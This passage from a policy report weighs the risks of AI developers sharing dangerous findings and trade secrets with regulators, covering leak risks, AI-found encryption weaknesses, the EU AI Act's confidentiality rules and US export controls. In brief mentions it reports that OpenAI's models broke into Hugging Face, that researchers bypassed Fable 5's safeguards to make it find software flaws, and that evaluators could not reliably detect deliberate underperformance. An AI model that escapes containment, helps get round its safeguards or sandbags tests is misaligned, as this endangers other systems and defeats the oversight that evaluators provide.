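For example, if a leaked attack on a popular product would do €1 billion of damage and the chance of a leak, p, is 2%, sharing the attack is justified only if it is worth more than €20 million to the recipient. It could easily be worth that much to the product's maker, which may need it to write a fix. It is worth almost nothing to a bank supervisor, who would give banks the same orders without it, so even a tiny risk of a leak is too much.

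Since nobody knows p, it is more practical to calculate the threshold above which sharing would be a mistake, which is B divided by H. If the detail is worth €50 million to a regulator and a leak would cost €1 billion, sharing makes sense unless the regulator has more than a 5% chance of leaking it. A developer and a regulator who disagree about the exact risk may still agree on whether it is above 5%.

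They may also disagree about the benefit B and the harm H, because these fall on different people. A German authority gains from knowing about a flaw, but everyone who uses the software bears the risk. The authority therefore has a reason to play down the harm when it judges its own request, while a developer that dislikes scrutiny has a reason to exaggerate it.

H should include only harm that would not have happened anyway. Suppose 50 companies already hold a file and each has a 2% chance of leaking it this year, so the chance that at least one leaks it is about 64%. Sharing the file with a regulator that has the same 2% chance raises the total by only about 0.7 percentage points, because the regulator's leak matters only if no company leaks the file. This favours giving regulators anything that dozens of companies already have, but it doesn't apply to unrepaired flaws, which few people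 outside the developer and the software's maker should know about. Developers should also be wary of using this argument repeatedly, because once the list of recipients is long, each new one seems to add almost no risk.

### Are regulators less secure than everyone else?

Hackers have accessed confidential company information held by regulators. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online a month later, and the agency said that the hackers had altered some of the correspondence. In April 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks, told Congress that intruders had accessed staff emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances.

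Attackers have also targeted EU institutions this year. Euronews' *State actors 'tried to hack EU officials' messaging apps'* (2026) relayed a warning in August from a cybersecurity body. Arghire's *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (2026) reported that an AI-assisted attack in November disrupted services at the Commission, which took some of them offline to contain it. The Commission had no evidence of a data breach, and neither case is a known leak.

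Developers and their partners have also had failures. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. After its models broke into Hugging Face that July, OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This was a containment failure rather than an information leak, but it raises doubts about how closely OpenAI was watching its own systems.

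Home governments lose secrets too, as the NSA did before WannaCry. A December headline on the page for YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) reported a hack of an intelligence system used by the CIA and the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The outlet is very critical of the Trump administration, so the claim needs better confirmation.

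We can't calculate a leak rate from any of this, because nobody has counted how many regulators held sensitive files for years without losing them, and some thefts go unnoticed. Even if the AI Office has leaked nothing in the 16 months since developers' duties under the AI Act began, that is weak evidence of good security, because an office with a 20% chance of a leak each year would have about a 74% chance of going that long without one.

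A fair assessment compares a regulator's security with that of the organisations that already hold the same information. These incidents give no good reason to think a well-run foreign regulator is less secure than a developer's commercial partners. Anthropic has let about 200 organisations use Mythos, so security alone is a weak reason for it to refuse a regulator some test scores. But sharing with an equally secure regulator still adds some risk, and security probably varies a great deal between national authorities. A developer can reasonably send a file to one authority and not another, provided it judges its partners by the same standard.

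### The encryption weaknesses that developers published

In late 2026 developers faced a harder version of the problem, because their models had found weaknesses in encryption, which takes years to replace. Websites, banks and messaging apps rely on public-key cryptography, whose security depends on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. Most of it uses RSA or elliptic curves. Future quantum computers could solve the problems behind both, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

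Anthropic published some of its findings in full. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so H was close to zero and other researchers could learn from the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted, thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis". The world was already choosing new encryption, so researchers could test the candidates before everyone depended on them.

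On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of the new standards depend on these problems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the company had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. *AI speeds up Europe's post-quantum encryption race* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had concluded that exploiting the results would take far more computing power than anyone could realistically have. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices but had no practical consequences for today's systems.

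A small part of this, the paper's title, leaked early. Charles Hoskinson, one of the many people briefed, wanted to be able to prove later that he had known about the paper, so he posted a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its title. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the text, but anyone can guess a text and check whether its hash matches. Michael DeBono had two AI models, Gemini and Fable, generate plausible titles until one matched. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) told the story in *Now It Can Be Told* and printed the full title before the paper was out.

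The leak did little harm because the announcement was due within hours, but it shows how a well-meaning recipient can reveal confidential information. The hashes of Anthropic's withheld April findings are much safer, since nobody can guess a long technical document word for word.

Partial secrecy caused its own problems. For days people argued about rumours that AI had broken the encryption in use today, and Faisal (2026) wrote in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the week's warnings rattled cryptocurrency markets. Aaronson could not see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours began, given that it posed no imminent threat. He seems to be right about that paper, because further delay protected very little and left people guessing.

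### The weaknesses that they withheld

On 2 December the NSA told operators of US national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use, but did not name the companies or the algorithms. In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in such encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute, and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

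The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They gave no reason for withholding the dates, but the dates could help a rival estimate how much work the discoveries took.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that in private conversations going back to the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also noted that the secret held for months, which suggests that a few organisations can keep one for a while.

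The NSA called the findings, together with quantum computers, a significant threat, but a statement it issued the same day with two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, because a weakness can be urgent years before anyone can exploit it. Spies are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new encryption can't protect the messages they have already copied.

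The NSA's technical guidance might also have hinted at where the weakness was, though an attacker could not conclude much from it. According to YAC News, the NSA told administrators to look for elliptic curves other than two particular ones. But Matishak and Martin pointed out that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken, and that US national security systems were not supposed to use them anyway.

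### Did the NSA ask the companies to stop?

According to Faisal's summary of a New York Times report, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reported that both firms had kept testing after the government asked them to stop expanding the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement didn't mention one, so it remains uncertain exactly what the NSA asked for.

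VandeHei wrote that the officials were motivated partly by fear that China could steal the work. That fear concerned security at the developers, not at foreign regulators. If officials doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI could protect the findings, they had reason to limit how much dangerous material existed at all, as well as who received it.

Shafi Goldwasser (2026), who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that how to disclose a discovery and whether to slow research are separate decisions. She supported care in disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to assess it and respond, but she opposed slowing the research. She argued that people can trust encryption only if it survives repeated attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical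 discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in demand for cryptography, though this argument doesn't depend on which products people buy. Castro (2026), writing for a Washington think tank in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, similarly warned that limits on research could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

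The dispute depends mainly on how soon someone else would find the same weaknesses. If a Chinese laboratory would find them within a year, stopping American research would leave defenders ignorant while an attacker caught up. But if nobody else could find them for five years, stopping would avoid creating a file worth stealing. Anthropic and OpenAI leaned towards the first view, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". The two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports their view because it suggests the discovery doesn't depend on one laboratory's luck. However, both used unreleased models that few others can match yet.

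Goldwasser's distinction seems right for the discoveries already made. Stopping research now wouldn't undo them, and everyone using the old encryption needs to replace it anyway. Continuing to develop these discoveries into a practical attack is more questionable, because each step towards one raises H, while defenders already know enough to start replacing the old encryption.

### What did other governments know?

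Governments and banks around the world use the same encryption, but the public doesn't know what the companies or Washington told other governments before 2 December. The joint statement mentions only the US government. The NSA may have privately told close intelligence partners such as Britain, though neither side has said so. The British assessment of the lattice papers concerned published work and shows nothing about the withheld findings.

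Politico reported that European officials had to weigh the risks and calm the public without reliable information, according to a Russian-language summary by Зеркало.az, *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). European governments were discussing the American warning with one another, and the Commission was consulting internally. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel asked whether outsiders would ever see the algorithms and expected Europe to receive the most important information late.

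At least one company outside the AI industry knew more. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed and couldn't yet share the details, YAC News reported. It made sense to tell Cloudflare because it handles much of the internet's traffic and can upgrade the encryption on many websites. But a national cybersecurity agency can also speed up these upgrades by setting rules for government systems. If the companies or the NSA briefed Cloudflare and not Germany's BSI, they would need some reason to think the BSI was more likely to leak or less able to help.

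Clark and Roussi (2026) reported in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies to judge whether their systems are secure. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so a weakness in Europe's encryption could be useful to it. There is no evidence that this affected what it disclosed. But Europeans can't easily check, particularly as Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption. Those safeguards may also stop honest European cryptographers from using the models to look for weaknesses themselves.

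Preneel's request to see the algorithms is the hardest to grant. A cryptographer would learn a lot from them, and publishing them would let independent experts check the companies' claims. But the information could stay dangerous for as long as the old encryption remains in use, so the risk of a leak from each recipient builds up over years. A government planning its move to new encryption only needs to know which kinds of encryption are affected, whether the replacements are safe and how quickly to act. The companies have answered the second question, and a confidential summary could cover the others without revealing an attack.

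In the meantime, other governments can learn something from how the companies are protecting themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and plan to finish the critical ones sooner. An executive order that President Trump signed in June set later deadlines, 2030 and 2031, for the most important systems. The companies' timetable isn't a direct measure of the danger, because they can probably move faster than a ministry with old equipment, but they chose it knowing what the weaknesses are.

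## Are trade secrets safe with a foreign regulator?

A developer's answers to a regulator can also harm the developer if a competitor reads them. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The problem arises mainly with the European Commission, which can demand a great deal of such information, whereas a central bank rarely needs it. The EU's rules as written protect trade secrets fairly well, but they depend on a small group of experts not disclosing what they have read.

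### What could a competitor learn?

A full answer to the Commission could expose a model's architecture and training methods. Maienza points out in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how its developer trained it rather than in its source code. Two lobbying papers in the German parliament's register list the details that worry companies. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* objects to describing each stage of training and any departure from standard architecture. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* raises the same concern about exact quantities of training data and the methods for producing synthetic data, which is training material written by other AI models.

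Efficiency gains are probably the most valuable secrets, but they lose their value quickly. Suppose a competitor learns a technique that cuts the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3. In the range Barnett cited, better methods cut that requirement by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The technique therefore gives the competitor a year of progress at the slow end and just over three months (log 3 ÷ log 60 of a year) at the fast end. A competitor who reads about it two years late may gain almost nothing.

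Plans for future models stay sensitive for even less time. A company that knows when its rival will launch can launch earlier or cut its prices. A description of a developer's security, by contrast, mainly helps thieves.

Some developers already publish much of what others keep secret. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, model size, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the architecture of its V3 model, the amount of training data (14.8 trillion tokens) and the number of chip hours used in training. Meta described at length how it made synthetic data for its Llama 3 models.

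DeepSeek and Meta had less to lose, because they also released their models' weights, from which anyone can work out the architecture. Their openness weakens the claim that such facts are too sensitive even for a confidential document, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's secrets are worthless.

Developers that keep their weights private still publish a lot about what their models can do, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. Commercial secrecy is therefore a much better reason to withhold how they built a model than to withhold what it can do.

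### Documented cases and suspicions

Hackers have stolen company documents from regulators, including the European Medicines Agency in 2020. Officials have also misused or mishandled such documents. In 2011, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration pleaded guilty to trading shares on confidential information about drug approvals.

The European Commission once gave a company's documents to a competitor. In the 1980s it was investigating the Dutch chemicals group Akzo after a complaint from a small British rival. Akzo said some of the documents in the case were confidential. The Commission disagreed and sent them to the rival before Akzo could challenge the decision in court. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision in 1986.

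A year earlier, the same court had ordered the Commission to compensate Stanley Adams, who had given it documents about price-fixing by his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission had given Roche copies that could identify him as the source, and then failed to warn him of the danger. Both cases are old and concern competition law, but they show that ordinary procedure, as well as hacking, can expose secrets.

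There is less evidence that officials pass secrets to domestic companies. In 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of using licensing procedures to extract foreign companies' technology, partly through expert reviewers with links to Chinese industry. The accusation drew heavily on surveys and confidential testimony from companies, and China denied it. China's 2019 foreign investment law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets they learn at work.

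American and Chinese developers might similarly suspect the Commission of favouring Mistral AI, the leading European developer. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, and BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, raised the danger of leaks to competitors in April 2026, when the Commission was consulting on its procedures. Neither cited a case in which the Commission had leaked an AI developer's secrets, but the Commission had had little opportunity to do so because it had not yet begun to use its powers.

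### Article 78 and the duty of secrecy

Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers under Article 78 of the EU AI Act. They must protect trade secrets (including source code), keep the data secure, and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

These duties leave the Commission wide discretion. It initially decides what is strictly necessary, and a developer that disagrees has to negotiate, go to court or risk a fine. Article 78 also sets no deadline for deletion. Since the Commission has at least five years to impose a fine, it has reason to keep evidence for years, although by then many technical secrets will have lost their value.

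The article protects trade secrets except in cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Mätzler reported that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool. If a developer hides misconduct by claiming secrecy, its own employees might therefore report it to the Office.

Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate protection, but they do not need the developer's consent. A Chinese developer might therefore worry about information reaching the US government, and an American one about information reaching a government with close ties to a competitor. Neither could easily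 judge the risk without knowing which arrangements exist and what they cover.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids individual EU officials and members of EU committees to disclose professional secrets, particularly about companies, even after they leave their posts. The court relied on an earlier version of this article in the Adams case, so a victim can obtain compensation. But a developer would have to prove its losses and that the leak came from the Commission. The source can be hard to prove, because a competitor that starts using a similar training technique may have stolen the idea or discovered it independently.

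Article 78 limits what the Commission may request and disclose, but it does not let a developer refuse a necessary request. The Commission can now fine a developer that refuses. Some critics think the law protects companies too much. *Secrecy Without Oversight* (Gauci, 2025) argues that a company can often obstruct or delay an authority merely by claiming that something is confidential. Given the Commission's powers, this seems overstated for general-purpose models.

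Gauci makes a better point in distinguishing public disclosure from confidential disclosure to a regulator. In a 2025 case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that a company can't decide for itself that secrecy overrides a person's right to an explanation. An authority or court has to weigh the two. That case concerned data protection law, so it doesn't settle disputes under the AI Act, but the same reasoning fits, because a regulator can't assess a company's claim of secrecy without seeing the material.

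### Who can read the Commission's file?

A company accused of breaking the Act has a right to see the evidence, and some of that evidence may come from its competitors. For example, if the Commission accused OpenAI of poor containment and cited Anthropic's answers as better practice, OpenAI would have a claim to see Anthropic's documents.

Under Article 8 of the European Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations and proceedings, OpenAI could see nothing until the Commission had sent its preliminary findings. It would then get the documents mentioned in the findings, with Anthropic's secrets blacked out. A limited number of named lawyers, economists and technical experts, acting for OpenAI but not employed by it, could normally read the whole file without redactions. They would have to agree not to share what they read or use it for other purposes, and the Commission could make them read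 it on its own premises. In exceptional cases, it could keep a document even from them if disclosure would do more harm than good.

CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called this access too broad and argued for limiting it to people who need to know. But a company facing a large fine needs someone on its side to read the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supported the file-access safeguards proposed in November for cases about AI systems, but asked for more protection for third parties that provide information.

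The weak point is that the regulation does not forbid advisers from taking jobs with the accused company or a competitor. An adviser who does so during the investigation or within three years of its end must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) described the aim as stopping secrets from flowing back into the market through such job moves. However, a technical expert who has understood a new training method will remember it without the documents.

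Article 9 lets the Commission ask a company to identify the secrets in each document, justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe what it has blacked out. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. Unmarked material doesn't lose its protection automatically, because the Commission has to ask first and can still choose to protect it. But a developer would be wise to mark its secrets when it sends them, and to do so selectively, because it may have to defend every claim.

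The Commission can disclose material over the company's objections if it decides the material is not secret or there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. The company has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything. The company therefore has a chance to go to court, which Akzo did not get, but little time to prepare. CCIA Europe wanted longer deadlines for large or complicated files.

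BSA (2026) asked for an independent hearing officer, as in EU competition cases. This was a good suggestion, because without one the Commission itself decides whether its need for disclosure outweighs a company's interest in secrecy.

A company that voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings agrees that the accused company may get access to them under Article 8. This could discourage Anthropic from volunteering information about industry practice in a case against OpenAI. It is unclear whether the rule covers briefings given before proceedings began, such as Anthropic's in the spring, if the Commission later adds them to a file. A developer giving a voluntary briefing should therefore agree in writing with the Commission on how it may use the information.

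### Experts with ties to the industry

Many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked for a developer or received research funding from one. These ties could lead an expert to assess a company too leniently, or to pass one company's secrets to another.

The AI Act's Scientific Panel has rules against both. Each of its 60 members has signed declarations of confidentiality and commitment, according to the European Commission. Under the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), these declarations commit members to act in the public interest and not to divulge confidential information they learn through the panel. Members must also comply with Article 339 and the Commission's rules on classified and sensitive information. During their two-year term, they can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.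 The regulation specifically mentions dismissal as the penalty for a breach of confidentiality.

Members also publish a declaration of interests. The form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) covers jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, advisory boards and research support over the previous five years, as well as current investments. The rules do not exclude people for past employment. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024 and is now on the panel. Such experience helps the panel ask good questions, and developers can check the declarations for possible conflicts.

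Most panel members will never see a developer's secrets. The member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people, to request confidential information. If the AI Office agrees, it gives access only to that member and the contributors to the task, normally two. They must first describe in writing how they will protect the data. The Office can refuse if it foresees a security risk.

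The Irish civil liberties group ICCL wants stricter limits. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argued that the Commission had to eliminate conflicts of interest because AI companies' heavy investment in universities and think tanks made those conflicts impossible to manage. ICCL warned that companies would otherwise overturn decisions in court. It cited a March 2024 judgment in favour of D&A Pharma, a drug company that had challenged the impartiality of the experts assessing its medicine.

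The danger is real, but a ban on all past ties would exclude many of the people best able to test a model. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) suggests a compromise for experts who evaluate models for the Commission. Until August 2028, they could come straight from a developer if they cut their current ties. After that, any conflict in the previous 12 months would exclude them. The proposal would also bar evaluators from working for any developer for 12 months after their appointment ended. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who have worked for a drug company in the past three years.

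The final regulation requires evaluators to declare their interests and remain independent during their appointment, but it sets no waiting period afterwards. An outside lawyer who reads a competitor's documents has to report certain new jobs for three years, but the regulation has no such rule for an evaluator who had access to a model's weights. Article 339 still binds the evaluator to secrecy, but Uuk's 12-month ban would add useful protection for developers too, because many of the secrets would be out of date by the time an evaluator could join a competitor.

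CCIA Europe also worried that one expert might test several competing models and mix up their secrets. The final regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's earlier appointments, but does not forbid the same expert from testing competing models. A ban would have a drawback, because an expert who has tested several models can tell when one company's results look implausible.

### What changed after the consultation?

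The final regulation shows which objections the Commission accepted.

| Request | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, instead of 14 days (CCIA Europe) | At least 21 days |
| A formal right to object to an expert (CCIA Europe) | Developers can object, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on this ground only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove their case |
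| Deletion of data held by experts (CCIA Europe) | Required once the data is no longer needed |
| Declarations of interests by experts (Uuk) | Required |
| No access to weights (BSA) | The Commission can still demand access |
| No power to switch off logging (CCIA Europe and BSA) | The Commission keeps the power |
| Published summaries of evaluations (Uuk) | No requirement |

The Commission mostly improved the procedure and kept its access powers. BSA had argued that evaluators could work through a controlled connection to the model, without the weights. It also warned that an EU demand for weights would encourage similar demands from countries with weaker security or hostile aims. An EU precedent would make it harder to defend refusing those countries, though they can make demands without one.

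Uuk replied to the broader argument by citing METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its set-up could not reliably detect a model that deliberately did badly on tests, and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. This shows that an ordinary connection can be inadequate, but it is weaker evidence for handing over the model's weights because, as Uuk described it, METR mainly needed to see the model's internal reasoning.

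### When does secrecy justify withholding?

A developer has a strong case for withholding a detail when it would help a competitor a lot and the regulator does not need it. The exact recipe for training a model usually meets both conditions. The AI Office can ask how the training affected the model's safety without knowing every setting, so the developer can reasonably start with a general description. If the Office later shows that it needs more, the developer should provide it.

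Some trade secrets matter to both competitors and regulators. For example, a new architecture might make a model cheaper to run while also making its reasoning harder for humans to follow. A competitor would want to know about it, but the AI Office should know too, because it affects whether anyone can monitor the model. The developer has a good case for redacting the details from anything that the public or a competitor will see, and for asking the Office to limit the number of readers, but a poor case for withholding them from the Office.

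Developers have the weakest case for secrecy about how they judged a model to be safe. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that safety claims depend on choices such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. It argues that the law doesn't compel developers to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public list of the types of choice they make. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must already explain some of this, because they have to tell the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. A competitor would learn little of value from the rest. Knowing that a developer stopped a hacking test while the scores were still rising, for example, would not help anyone build a better model.

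Companies may also call a failed safeguard commercially sensitive because customers might leave if they heard about it. That loss would come from customers knowing the truth about the product, not from a competitor copying an idea. A developer can fairly redact the technical details of the failure until it fixes the problem, but the regulator should still learn that the safeguard failed.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has redacted a valuable technique or an embarrassing result. Uuk's proposal for published summaries, with trade secrets removed, would have helped. The Commission could also ask developers to describe each redaction in the reports they publish, as it already can for documents in formal proceedings. Short descriptions such as "details of a training method" or "results of a failed safety test" would help outsiders decide which redactions to ask about, while giving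 competitors almost nothing.

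## Can a developer's own government stop it from sharing?

In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from letting any foreigner use its two newest models, then lifted the ban 18 days later. It is much less clear whether the government can legally stop a developer from describing a model to a foreign regulator. The June order applied to the models themselves, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

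### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models" to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

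US export rules count foreign governments as foreign persons. The order therefore covered Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

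Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an item that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The department has often sent such "is informed" letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner in the world, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

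The letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, as Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. It did not set out the evidence. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that this gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same flaws. If so, the ban did not keep this particular ability out of China, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

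Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evidence and for the criteria he would use to lift the order (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether he had bypassed the consultation between departments that the 2018 Act requires before the government lists an emerging technology. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no such consultation and that the letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

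European Commission spokesman Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". He said the episode further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*.

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He noted in the same letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases for these models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had sued to overturn the order but dropped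 the case once access returned.

### Did the directive cover information about the models?

A developer's own government probably cannot stop it from sharing information about a model's capabilities. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* summarises clauses that cover sending the model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreigner in the United States, but do not mention test results, risk assessments or briefings. On the day of the order, Anthropic described how testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards in a public statement that any foreign regulator could read (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

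The events of May also suggest that the US government treated sharing information about a model differently from giving access to it. While the White House was blocking wider access to Mythos, Anthropic briefed the Commission on the model and hosted its officials in San Francisco. There are no reports that the US government objected to the briefing or the visit.

The Commerce Department's description of what it was controlling leaves some doubt. Mayer Brown pointed out that the department seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology, when earlier rules had covered only a model's weights or source code. If "the model" means more than a file of numbers, it is hard to separate the model from information about it. A complete description of its architecture and training might count as part of the model, though a list of test scores clearly would not.

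### When does telling a foreigner something count as an export?

US export rules cover information as well as goods. They define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing method. Emailing controlled technology to Berlin is an export. Describing it to a German visitor in California also counts, as a "deemed export" to Germany. When Commission officials went to San Francisco in May, an engineer could therefore have exported a controlled design by explaining it to them.

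Most technology can go to Europe without a licence. A company needs one only if the information is on the government's control list for that destination, or if a special rule or a private letter from the government covers it. A Biden administration rule would have put the weights of advanced models on the list, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. No public rule now requires a licence to tell a European regulator what an AI model can do. But a foreign regulator cannot look up whether a developer has received a private letter. Anthropic announced its letter within hours, but another company might not disclose one.

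Export controls don't cover published information. A developer can therefore put a summary on its website, while a fuller version sent only to the AI Office could in theory need a licence. The exemption makes sense because it protects free speech and because information can't be taken back once it is public. But it gives developers another reason to put what they can in a public summary.

Developers need to take more care with specific findings. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's outputs might be controlled technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. The control list already includes some technology for developing software that breaks into computers. It exempts reports of a flaw to the people who repair it or coordinate the repair, so an American developer can tell a foreign software maker about a flaw in its product. Sending working attack code to a foreign central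 bank does not fit that exemption well, but another exception allows many such exports to friendly countries.

Lawyers disagree most about whether ordinary use of a model over the internet is an export. The user gets answers to questions but never sees the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export control bureau advised companies that using software remotely like this was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access eventually gives away part of the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). The essay answers that engineers can also, with difficulty,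 reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version as a deemed export. This seems a good answer, though no judge has considered it.

A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule controls the chips, so it does not settle whether a conversation with a model is an export.

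| What the developer shares | Position under US export rules | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Published summaries and scores | Outside the rules | Settled |
| Unpublished summaries and scores | Probably free to share, because they don't explain how to build or run the model | Fairly clear |
| Elicitation methods | Might be technology for using the model | Unsettled |
| Architecture and training methods | Might be technology for developing the model | Unsettled |
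| An unrepaired flaw | Exempt when reported for repair, but attack code sent to others may be controlled | Mostly settled |
| Use of the model | Treated as an export in June 2026, against earlier guidance | Disputed |
| Weights | The best fit for export controls | Fairly clear, though no public rule lists them |

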